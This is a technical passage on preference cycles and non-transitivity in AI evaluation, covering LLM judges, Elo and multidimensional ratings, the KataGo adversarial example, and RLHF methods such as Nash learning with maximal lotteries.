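Researchers who study model judges usually look for cycles of three items. If every comparison has a winner, this is enough to tell whether any cycle exists. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that any longer cycle then includes three items that form a cycle themselves. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. A judge that picked each winner by flipping a coin would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples on average.

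In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of roughly 800 instructions that normally ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. For each instruction, the researchers instead took answers from three models and had the judge compare every pair. They presented each pair in both orders, ran each order twice, and averaged the judge's probabilities.

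Their main measure is the share of instructions on which the three verdicts break transitivity. They count a probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so three comparisons have 27 possible outcomes, 14 of which break transitivity. Only two of those 14 are cycles, and the other 12 are inconsistent mixtures of wins and ties.

The second, softer measure uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict each pair's win rate from the other two pairs, then measures how far the observed rate is from the prediction. In one case, GPT-4-Turbo as judge split evenly between its own answers and those of GPT-4o, and preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo's answers would also beat those of Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The actual figure was 72%, which deviates from the prediction but doesn't create a cycle.

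The table gives the percentage of instructions that broke transitivity, first with near-even verdicts counted as ties and then without:

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| A far ahead, B and C close | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
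| A and B close, C far behind | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| All three close | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

Actual cycles were rare, occurring in less than 3% of instructions in every case. Most violations in the columns with ties came from mixtures of wins and ties. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most violations when all three models were similar, which is when mistakes are most likely. On the softer measure, where zero is a perfect fit, its average deviation was between 0.11 and 0.14, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

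### Position bias and its effect on rankings

Many of the verdicts depended on which answer the judge saw first. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the three similar models, it favoured the same answer in both orders on all three pairs for only 217 instructions. Only one of the 23 cycles came from these instructions, and the other 22 came from the remaining 590 or so, where the order changed at least one verdict. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause but that the judge's reasoning can also be non-transitive. A single cycle is weak evidence for non-transitive reasoning. Position bias may not fully explain the other 22 cycles either, because the order is most likely to matter when two answers are close in quality.

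Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step before deciding made it less sensitive to the order but increased the number of cycles from 23 to 47. All but one of the 47 were again on instructions where the order changed a verdict.

The order in which the two answers appeared affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments on over 96% of instructions, yet the model produced few actual cycles. Xu and colleagues averaged its judgments over both orders, and they suspect that other biases, such as a preference for longer answers, then decided the result. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so a judge can produce few cycles and still be inaccurate.

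The researchers also compared 20 models over all the instructions. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers in both orders and the results were averaged, the win rates contained no cycle. When they used one randomly chosen order and a single verdict for each comparison, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. The answers were the same in both analyses, so the less careful measurement produced this cycle.

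Even without cycles, the rankings depended on the baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each one as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same position in every ranking, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Some of this instability is expected when models are nearly equal, because a small change in win rates can swap their positions.

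Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores gave a ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. With a correction for answer length in both methods, Kendall's τ rose from 0.821 to 0.863, which means that the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. The improvement came from using more opponents, and the method still produced one score per model.

### Newer judges

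Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four model judges compare summaries from eight systems for each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, the share of documents with a cycle reached two thirds with one judge.

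The second set of figures looks more alarming partly because each document has 56 triples. If 0.8% of triples were cyclic and the cycles were spread evenly, about 36% of documents would have at least one. Llama-3.1-70B, the judge with that rate, had cycles in 33% of documents. Mistral-Small's cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. Its rate of 4.1% would put a cycle in about 90% of documents if spread evenly, but only half had one. In the worst document, 30% of the triples were cyclic, slightly more than coin flips would produce on average.

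Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the cycles by finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. Compared with ranking systems by their share of wins, this improved agreement with human ratings for one judge, reduced it for another and made no difference for two. Each change amounted to one pair of systems out of 28, so the test could not have detected a small benefit.

The rate of cycles varies considerably between judges and tasks. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates exclude cases where one answer had already won two comparisons, since the third result could not complete a cycle. The rates are therefore higher than they would be as a share of all triples, so they are not directly comparable with Gupta and Kumar's.

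Some violations of transitivity persist when researchers change the order of presentation. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models to choose between situations that violate different moral principles. For the most serious violations, Llama 4's choices were intransitive in both orders, and the inconsistency involved the same three principles each time. In the original order, the choices of GPT-5.2 and Gemini on the same situations fitted a single ranking of seven principles. Position bias alone is less likely to explain an inconsistency that persists when the order changes.

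### Human votes on language models

Clear cycles are hard to find in human votes on language models. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed, the cyclic part was slightly larger than chance would explain, but no single cycle stood out. The excess remained when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair from 100 to 50 or 200 (p = 0.046 and 0.008). Xing notes that the votes come from many people and prompts, so combining them could produce a cyclic part even if every voter were consistent.

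*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined a selection of models in another set of Arena votes. The win rates did not satisfy the assumption of a total ordering, although GPT-4 won more than half of its comparisons against each of the other models. A model that beats all the others cannot be part of a cycle, so any cycles among the others would not affect first place. An evaluator may therefore be able to identify the best model even when a complete ranking is impossible.

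### Which cycles favour preferences over scores

A cycle caused by noise or bias gives no reason to prefer comparisons to scores, because a preference function that reproduced it would be reproducing a mistake. One way to detect noise is to repeat the comparisons. In an experiment published in 1957, the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students which crime was more serious in every pair drawn from a list of 13, and asked again two months later. He found 341 cycles the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90% of the first set did not recur. The cycles that did recur involved crimes that the students had ranked very close together. The total number of cycles can therefore be stable even when nearly all of them are accidents.

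Repeating a comparison does not detect bias, because a biased judge may make the same mistake every time. Reversing the order of the answers can reveal position bias, but not a preference for longer answers. Cycles in the judgments of models are therefore weak evidence that pairwise preferences can express more than scalar metrics, especially since most of the cycles in Xu and colleagues' data came from instructions where the order of the answers affected the judgment.

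Disagreement among judges is a better reason to doubt a single score. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyzed votes on 23 models from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), cast between April and July 2025, and divided them by the language of the prompt. For some pairs of models, people's preference depended on whether they wrote in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. Such reversals do not necessarily produce a cycle, but they mean that no single ranking can be right for every group.

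Similar disagreement can exist within one language model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles in a model's repeated choices may arise because the model draws on different rankings on different occasions, so they need not be noise. The adviser with three classrooms is in the same situation.

In these cases, pooled preferences can record the cycle, which a single score cannot, but they do not record who disagreed with whom. In Condorcet's example, the pooled result is a 2-to-1 majority for each pair, whereas a separate set of scores for each judge would preserve all three rankings. Pooled preferences are most useful when the evaluator does not know which votes belong together. If the evaluator knows the groups, separate scores can be more informative.

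Cycles can also come from several legitimate criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated each metric as a voter that ranks the models, using published results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. The metrics included accuracy, running time and length of output. For each subject, it tried every combination of three metrics out of six and searched for three models that formed a cycle. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This suggests that cycles are easy to find when criteria conflict, but not how common they are, because a single cycle among all those combinations was enough for a subject to count.

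Each metric ranks the models consistently in these comparisons, so the cycle isn't the result of a judge's mistake. It reflects a real conflict between accuracy, speed and length, which a single score would hide by giving each a fixed weight. Among the cycles described here, this is the strongest case for preferences, provided that it makes sense to choose the model that wins on most metrics. Often it doesn't, because a model that is slightly faster and slightly briefer would beat one that is far more accurate. Recording each metric separately would preserve the conflict and show how large the differences are.

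## Systems that beat one another in a cycle

The rules of Go decide the winner, so a cycle among Go programs can't come from a judge who favours longer answers or whichever answer came first. It can come from chance if each pair has played only a few games. In a contest with enough games, a cycle reflects how the players perform against each other, and a rating system that gives each player one number can't represent it.

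### Elo ratings for rock, paper and scissors

If one player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, the result of every match between them is certain. Yet Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning in each match, as Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. Like any Bradley–Terry fit, Elo matches only each player's total wins, and equal ratings do this because each player wins half its matches. Three players who tossed a coin to decide every match would get the same ratings.

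Rock, paper and scissors players have equal Elo ratings only as long as the field is balanced. Suppose a second rock player joins, every pair plays equally often, and the two rock players split their matches. Paper now wins two thirds of its matches and scissors one third. Elo puts paper about 92 points above the rock players, and the rock players 92 points above scissors. It predicts that paper will beat scissors 74% of the time, although paper always loses to scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that copies of a weak opponent can inflate a player's rating in this way. Elo is still widely used, including for language models, according to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026).

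Cycles can also appear among systems that nobody designed to produce them. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) describes three teams of simulated footballers, chosen from ten that researchers had trained in different ways, and calls their results non-transitive. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, and B won or drew 71.1% against C. These figures count draws in favour of the team named first, so if more than 19.4% of the games between A and B were draws, A lost to B more often than it won.

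### Ratings with more than one number

Giving each player several numbers can represent a cycle only if the prediction depends on how one player's numbers combine with the opponent's. An analyst might instead rate players on attack, defence and speed, and predict the winner by giving these qualities the same weights in every match. Balduzzi and colleagues note that the weighted sum is a single number, so this method amounts to Elo.

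The simplest rule of this kind gives each player two numbers, x and y. The log-odds that A beats B are then

ℓ(A, B) = x(A) y(B) − y(A) x(B)

Swapping the players reverses the sign, as it should. If y is 1 for every player, the formula becomes x(A) − x(B), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

The formula is easier to understand if each player is a point on a plane. A is the favourite if an anticlockwise turn of less than half a circle around the origin leads from A to B. The farther the two points are from the origin, the more confident the prediction. Three points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 2 reproduce the cycle:

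| Player | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1.73 |
| Paper | −1 | −1.73 |

The log-odds that rock beats scissors are 2 × 1.73 − 0 × (−1) = 3.46, which corresponds to a probability of 97%. For scissors against paper, they are (−1) × (−1.73) − 1.73 × (−1), which is also 3.46, and paper against rock gives the same result. All three probabilities would be 70% on a circle of radius 1, and they approach 100% as the radius grows.

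Bertrand and colleagues prove that one pair of numbers per player can represent a game with no cycles or a game in which a single cycle runs through all the players, but nothing in between. If each pair is plotted as a point, the game has a cycle when the origin lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, as it does for the triangle formed by rock, scissors and paper. If all the points lie to one side of the origin, there is no cycle.

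Games that mix the two need more pairs of numbers per player. The model applies the formula to each pair and adds the results. With ten players, five pairs per player are enough to reproduce any table of win rates strictly between 0 and 1, but that takes 100 numbers to describe 45 win rates. These models are useful only when a few numbers per player capture most of the pattern.

Chen and Joachims's blade-chest model of 2016 was an early version. Each player has one list of numbers for attack (the blade) and another for defence (the chest), as Duan, Li and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*. For each entry in the lists, the model multiplies A's blade by B's chest and subtracts the product of B's blade and A's chest. The sum of these differences is the log-odds that A beats B. With one entry in each list, this is the formula above. In another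 version, A is the favourite if its blade is closer to B's chest than B's blade is to A's chest.

The multidimensional Elo of Balduzzi and colleagues keeps an ordinary rating, r, and adds one or more pairs of numbers to account for what the rating misses:

ℓ(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + x(A) y(B) − y(A) x(B)

The ratings correspond to the score part that HodgeRank separates out, and the remaining terms approximate the cyclic part. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that adding copies of players can still manipulate multidimensional Elo, but not Nash averaging, the other method in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*.

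Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating. If a game has no cycles, they can choose the numbers so that every y is positive, and then rewrite the formula using a strength, s = x/y, and a consistency, c = y:

ℓ(A, B) = c(A) c(B) (s(A) − s(B))

The stronger player is always the favourite, and the consistencies determine by how much. A very consistent player rarely loses to weaker opponents and rarely beats stronger ones. In the game where A beats both B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 with consistencies of 0.013, 3.03 and 1.52 reproduce all three win rates and put A first. A's consistency is close to zero because all its matches are nearly even. Other strengths and consistencies fit equally well, so the gaps between strengths have no fixed meaning.

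### How much the extra numbers improve prediction

Balduzzi and colleagues compared Elo with multidimensional Elo on eight Go programs: seven versions of AlphaGo, and a program called Zen. Three of them formed a cycle. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which suggests moves:

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
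|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gave the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while multidimensional Elo gave the right one in all three. Across all eight programs, multidimensional Elo reduced the typical error in the win rates from about 11 percentage points to 5, and reduced the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, by about a tenth. These figures measure how closely the ratings fit observed results, not how well they predict matches left out of the fit. Multidimensional Elo used 24 numbers to describe only 28 pairs of programs, while Elo used 8, so a closer fit is unsurprising.

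Duan and colleagues tested predictions on held-out data and found almost no improvement over the Bradley–Terry model. In a dataset of 5,000 matches between 35 characters in the fighting game Street Fighter IV, the Bradley–Terry and blade-chest models each predicted 53.29% of the held-out winners. A more general model, which also learns how the players' numbers should combine, reached 53.55%, but its accuracy varied by about 0.8 percentage points between test splits. On four other datasets (two sushi surveys, joke ratings and an election), neither blade-chest nor the more general model beat Bradley–Terry by more than 0.11 percentage points.

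Duan and colleagues argue that average accuracy can hide a model's failure to represent cycles. In their example, five players form several cycles, and a model that can't represent cycles picks the wrong favourite in two of eight pairs. Its accuracy is 64.6%, compared with 66.7% for a model that gets every favourite right. The difference is small because the two misjudged pairs met only three times each, while the others met 15 times each. But two wins to one is weak evidence that the favourite is the better player, so the cycles might not be real.

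The same doubt applies to their count of cycles. They report no cycles among 10 kinds of sushi, with about 2,200 comparisons per pair, but a share of 26.9% among 100 kinds, with about five comparisons per pair. For the fighting game, with about eight matches per pair, the share is 23.9%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. The 26.9% figure can't be quite right as a share of triples, because at most 25.8% of triples among 100 items can be cyclic. Still, the cycles appear in the datasets with few comparisons per pair, which suggests that many are due to chance.

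Bertrand and colleagues ran a more controlled test by mixing a game that fits Elo perfectly with a purely cyclic one. They hid 20% of the win rates and predicted them from the rest. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in percentage points:

| Game | Elo | One pair of numbers | Two pairs of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Elo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% Elo, 25% cyclic | 10 | 10 | 3 |
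| 50% Elo, 50% cyclic | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| 25% Elo, 75% cyclic | 25 | 11 | 2 |
| Purely cyclic | 28 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

One pair of numbers barely improved on Elo until the cyclic part dominated. This fits the proof that a single pair can't represent both parts. Two pairs can, and using them sharply reduced the error in every mixed game.

Bertrand and colleagues then tested their ratings on tables of results between computer players, which Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) had compiled for *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. On average, the ratings predicted hidden results better than Elo or multidimensional Elo did. The gains were largest in games known for cycles, such as a simplified form of poker and Blotto, in which players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields. In Connect Four and a small version of the board game Quoridor, additional numbers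 did not improve the predictions, and Bertrand and colleagues could not explain why. The comparison may be unfair to multidimensional Elo, because they fitted it to win rates, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues define it with log-odds.

Elo left less room for improvement in games between humans. On professional StarCraft II results, the additional numbers fitted chance variation, so Bertrand and colleagues had to add a penalty that pulled every consistency towards 1. With the penalty, their ratings could do better than Elo, but by less than in games between computer players. In online chess between strong players, they found no cyclic part once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft was less clearly transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

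### The same formula for responses to a prompt

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to responses from language models. Its General Preference Model takes the same input as a reward model, one response at a time, and gives each response between one and four pairs of numbers. The prompt determines how much each pair counts. Unlike a reward model's output, these pairs can represent cycles.

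The General Preference Model needs less computation than a preference model, which has to read two responses together. Comparing 100 responses with one another takes 100 readings with the General Preference Model, but 4,950 with a preference model, even if it reads each pair only once. The General Preference Model's formula also guarantees that swapping two responses reverses the predicted preference. A preference model that reads both responses in sequence may give a different answer when their order changes.

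Zhang and colleagues first built four datasets in which preferences run in a cycle, such as honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, and a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, or about 67%. The reward model came fairly close to that limit on three of the four datasets, with more than 61%, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as behaving like a random guess. The experiment confirms that the formula works on text, but only for cycles that the researchers built into the data.

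On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a base model of 2 billion parameters, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with one of 8 billion. These are the best results among four output sizes, but even the smallest, one pair of numbers, improved on the reward model. RewardBench consists mostly of choices between two responses to a prompt. Isolated pairs can't form a cycle, so a single number per response is enough for a perfect score on them. The gain must therefore come from something other than representing cycles in the test, perhaps from how the additional numbers affect learning.

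Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train a language model, and compared its answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo. They made 12 comparisons, covering two sizes of the preference or reward model, two training methods and three rounds of training. In all 12, the General Preference Model led to a higher win rate but also to longer answers. In the most extreme case, the answers averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the reward model. After a correction for length, the General Preference Model was ahead in only two comparisons. Its apparent advantage in training may therefore be largely due to longer answers.

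### A Go champion that loses to a weak player

In 2022, researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. It won most of its games against KataGo, but it was so poor at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo, so the game results form a cycle without anyone having to judge the quality of play.

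The attacking program drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo played as if the stones were safe until it was too late to save them. The researchers later found that a skilled human could learn the attack and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Further training on such positions protected KataGo against the original attack. Some of the same researchers later tested this and other defences, and found that new attacking programs trained against the defended versions could still beat them.

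A single rating for the attacking program would depend almost entirely on which opponents it played. It would rank near the top if it mostly played KataGo and near the bottom if it mostly played amateurs. KataGo's rating would hardly reveal its weakness, because very few opponents exploit it. A full table of pairwise results would show the weakness, but only after someone had found such an opponent and included it, so for years before the attack KataGo's results would have looked transitive.

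### Why cycles may shrink among the strongest players

The amateurs and the attacking program are both far from perfect play. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that cycles are most common among players of middling strength and rarer among the strongest. They compare games that people enjoy to a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the variety of styles that beat one another in cycles. The spinning top is also narrow at its base, because few ways of playing lose to almost everything else.

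Some of the cycles in the wide part are enormous but of little practical interest, because nobody trying to win would play the strategies in them. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each strategy uses its opening moves to signal its number to the opponent. A shared table then specifies which of the two should win, and the other deliberately loses. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle. Even in noughts and crosses, this method can produce any pattern among 47 strategies.

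To study more ordinary play, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players for each of several games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board. They used standard search programs, varied how far ahead each one looked, and added some that tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used players from the project that trained the AlphaStar program. They then found a mix of players that no single player beats on average, removed the players in that mix, and repeated this with those remaining. If one player beats all the others, the mix contains only that player, whereas a cycle requires several. The size of each mix shows how much cyclic variety exists at that level.

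In the real games, the groups were largest at middle levels of skill and became small towards the top, though they did not always shrink to a single player. Even on the tiny Go board, some variety was needed among the strongest players. In Blotto, however, the groups kept growing as play improved. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that game theorists created Blotto for study, not for people to enjoy. Benchmark designers cannot assume that a new contest between AI systems will resemble chess more than Blotto.

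The method of choosing players may also have contributed to the narrow top. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 strategies, so any sample is a tiny fraction of them. The stronger players in the sample searched further ahead using the same few algorithms, which may have made them play alike. None of the search programs had trained to exploit a particular opponent, as KataGo's attacker had. Czarnecki and colleagues mention exploits of this kind, including some that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. The spinning top therefore describes players who try to be good in general, and it is weaker evidence that cycles are rare among strong players when an opponent studies one system's weaknesses.

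Cycles among players of middling strength can also stall training. In another experiment, Czarnecki and colleagues started with a small group of weak players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled, because each new player beat the current group but not necessarily the players already replaced. Large enough groups reached the strongest players in almost all the real games. A developer who tracked progress only by wins against the latest opponents could miss that a system was cycling.

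### One factor behind most benchmark scores

Researchers usually test language models on tasks rather than against one another. Balduzzi and colleagues treat this as a contest between systems and tasks. If each score equals the system's skill minus the task's difficulty, one number per system is enough, and the systems rank in the same order on every task.

Benchmark scores for language models come fairly close to this pattern. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects differ, and statistical analyses typically find that a single factor explains most of the variation. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this regularity in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. The index assigns a capability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark. It predicts a higher score the further the capability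 exceeds the difficulty, using an S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry model does. Because it estimates capability and difficulty separately, it can place two models on the same scale even if they have taken few of the same tests.

This is good evidence that one number can summarise broad progress. It is weaker evidence about models of similar ability, because the variation that a factor explains depends on which models are in the data. The following constructed example includes two older models, D and E, and three recent ones:

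| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| C | 79 | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The average score across the three benchmarks explains 99.9% of the variation between models. Yet A beats B on two of the benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A user could safely rely on the average to choose between a recent model and an older one, but neither the average nor a count of benchmark wins helps in choosing among A, B and C. For that, the user needs to know which benchmark is closest to the intended work and whether a difference of one or two points is more than chance.

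## Training on preferences without a reward score

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually collect comparisons and then turn them into scores. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two responses to a prompt they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to those choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

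Two papers from 2024 propose training on preferences without reward scores. Munos and colleagues call their approach Nash learning from human feedback. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method, self-play preference optimization. Both papers show mathematically that training on preferences can reach solutions that training on a reward model cannot. The evidence that it produces better systems is much weaker.

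### Choosing a response when none is best

A reward model gives training an obvious goal, which is to write the response with the highest score. A preference model takes two responses to a prompt, y and z, and returns P(y ≻ z), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. There may be no best response, because preferences can form a cycle in which each response loses to another.

Both papers solve this with a maximal lottery, a probability mix of responses that no other response beats more than half the time. If p(z) is the probability of giving response z, then for every response y the mix must satisfy

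Σ p(z) × P(z ≻ y) ≥ 1/2

Swamy and colleagues call the maximal lottery a minimax winner or von Neumann winner. Munos and colleagues call it a Nash equilibrium, because it solves a game in which two players each submit a response and the preferred one wins. If both players use the maximal lottery, neither can gain by switching. At least one maximal lottery always exists.

When three responses form a cycle, the lottery picks each one with probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. In rock–paper–scissors, all the margins are equal, so each option has a probability of one third. When one response beats every other more than half the time, the lottery always picks that response.

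The lottery can therefore differ from a fitted score even without a cycle. In the game where A narrowly beats both rivals and B easily beats C, the maximal lottery always picks A, but a Bradley–Terry fit can put B first. A reward model favours whichever option has the highest average win rate in the training data. Swamy and colleagues liken reward models to Copeland's rule, which picks the option that beats the most others, but the comparison is inexact because Copeland's rule would also pick A.

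Swamy and colleagues also argue that a reward model serves a divided population badly. If half the raters prefer one response and half prefer another, a tiny error in the scores can lead to a system that always gives the first and leaves half the people dissatisfied. But a maximal lottery has much the same problem. If 51% of people prefer the first response, it always gives that response, and if the figure falls to 49%, it always gives the second. It mixes responses only when there is a cycle or an exact tie.

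### Three types of people

Munos and colleagues illustrate the advantage of mixing with three responses and three types of people. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. On the other pairs, each type is equally likely to choose either response. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and types 2 and 3 each make up 1/3 + ε/2. The table shows what happens when ε is slightly above or below zero, assuming that each response appears equally often in the training data:

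| | ε = 0.03 | ε = −0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, type 2, type 3 | 30.3%, 34.8%, 34.8% | 36.3%, 31.8%, 31.8% |
| y₂ beats y₁ | 65.2% | 68.2% |
| y₁ beats y₃ | 67.4% | 65.9% |
| y₃ beats y₂ | 67.4% | 65.9% |
| Response with the highest score | y₁ | y₂ |
| Maximal lottery over y₁, y₂, y₃ | 0.348, 0.348, 0.303 | 0.318, 0.318, 0.363 |

In the first column, y₁ has the highest score because it wins 51.1% of its comparisons on average, against 50% for y₃ and 48.9% for y₂. A system that maximizes the score therefore always gives y₁. When the share of type 1 rises by six percentage points, the system always gives y₂ instead. In the lottery, the same shift changes each response's probability by at most six percentage points.

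The fitted scores are also wrong about the pair that matters most. For ε = 0.03, y₂ beats y₁ 65.2% of the time, but the fitted scores are about 0.03, −0.03 and 0, which implies that y₁ beats y₂ 51.5% of the time.

Munos and colleagues consider the lottery better aligned with the diversity of people's preferences. This is true in a limited sense. When the lottery is compared with a system that always gives y₁, people prefer each in exactly half of the comparisons, so they do not prefer the lottery on average. The lottery protects against the worst case because no alternative beats it, whereas y₂ clearly beats y₁. Individuals still get a random response, so someone of type 1 receives y₁ about as often as y₂, although they always prefer y₂. A system that knew each person's type could do better than either method.

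In practice, the switch is also less abrupt, because developers penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. With this penalty, the best probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives all three responses equally often and τ is 0.05, the value that Munos and colleagues used for their reward-model baseline. For ε = 0.03, the trained model would give y₁ 54% of the time, y₂ 16% and y₃ 30%. For ε = −0.03, the figures for y₁ and y₂ swap. This change is still much larger than the lottery's.

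### Dependence on the training data

The highest-scoring response also depends on how often each response appears in the data. Suppose ε is still 0.03, but y₃ makes up a fifth of the training responses and y₁ and y₂ each make up two fifths. Most of the informative comparisons are now between y₁ and y₂, so y₂ gets the highest score, although nobody's preferences have changed. The maximal lottery stays the same because it depends only on the three win probabilities.

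Munos and colleagues prove that reward models depend on the training responses in this way whenever the Bradley–Terry model does not fit the preferences. This matters when developers train in several rounds, because the language model writes different responses after each round and a reward model fitted to the old ones may no longer be the best fit. They argue that developers would have to train the reward model again from scratch, whereas they could keep a preference model and add new comparisons to it. They acknowledge that a preference model learned from limited data will also be less accurate for responses unlike those it was trained on. The proof covers a perfectly learned preference model, and a real one may need retraining too.

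### Average score and chance of winning

Another of their arguments applies even when scores reproduce every preference. Suppose y₁, y₂ and y₃ have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, ln 9 and ln 2. Without restrictions, y₂ is best by any standard. But suppose a system must give y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. It can either mix the two, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, or always give y₃.

The mix has an average score of (ln 9)/3, or 0.73, which is higher than y₃'s score of 0.69. Yet y₃ beats y₁ with probability 2/3 and y₂ with probability 2/11, so it beats the mix with probability

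2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99

or about 50.5%. The two objectives disagree because a large lead in score adds less to the chance of winning than it does to the average score.

Munos and colleagues point out that a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model can have a similar effect to this artificial-looking restriction. The example is a reason to think carefully about what to maximize, but it does not show that preferences contain information the scores lack. A developer could calculate every win probability from the scores and maximize the chance of winning directly.

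### Learning to summarize

Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, a method for training a language model towards the maximal lottery. For each prompt, the model being trained writes one response and an opponent writes another. The preference model estimates the probability that the first response is better. Training makes the first response more likely if this probability is above one half and less likely if it is below, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

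The opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model. If a model plays only against itself, it may keep circling around the equilibrium, as rock–paper–scissors players do if each always adapts to the other's last move. Playing only against the starting model may teach it to beat that one opponent and lose to others. Munos and colleagues prove that, with the blend, an idealized version of the method converges, and that after T steps its distance from the equilibrium, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

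This guarantee provides little information about their experiment, which used 10,000 steps and τ = 0.008. With those numbers the bound is about 12.5, so the trained model could make a typical equilibrium response about 270,000 times less likely than it should be and still satisfy the bound. The proof also assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities, while the experiment used approximate updates to a neural network.

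The task was to summarize posts from Reddit. The preference model and the reward model each had 3 billion parameters and learned from 92,820 human choices. On held-out choices, the preference model agreed with people about 78% of the time at its best and the reward model about 76%. The researchers then trained 12 Nash variants and one reward-model baseline from the same starting model, and asked a larger model judge, PaLM 2 Large, to compare their summaries. Each result comes from 2,000 samples and has a margin of error of up to 2.3 percentage points. These are the results for the variants that differ only in how much of the starting model they blend into the opponent:

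| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against the reward-model baseline |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
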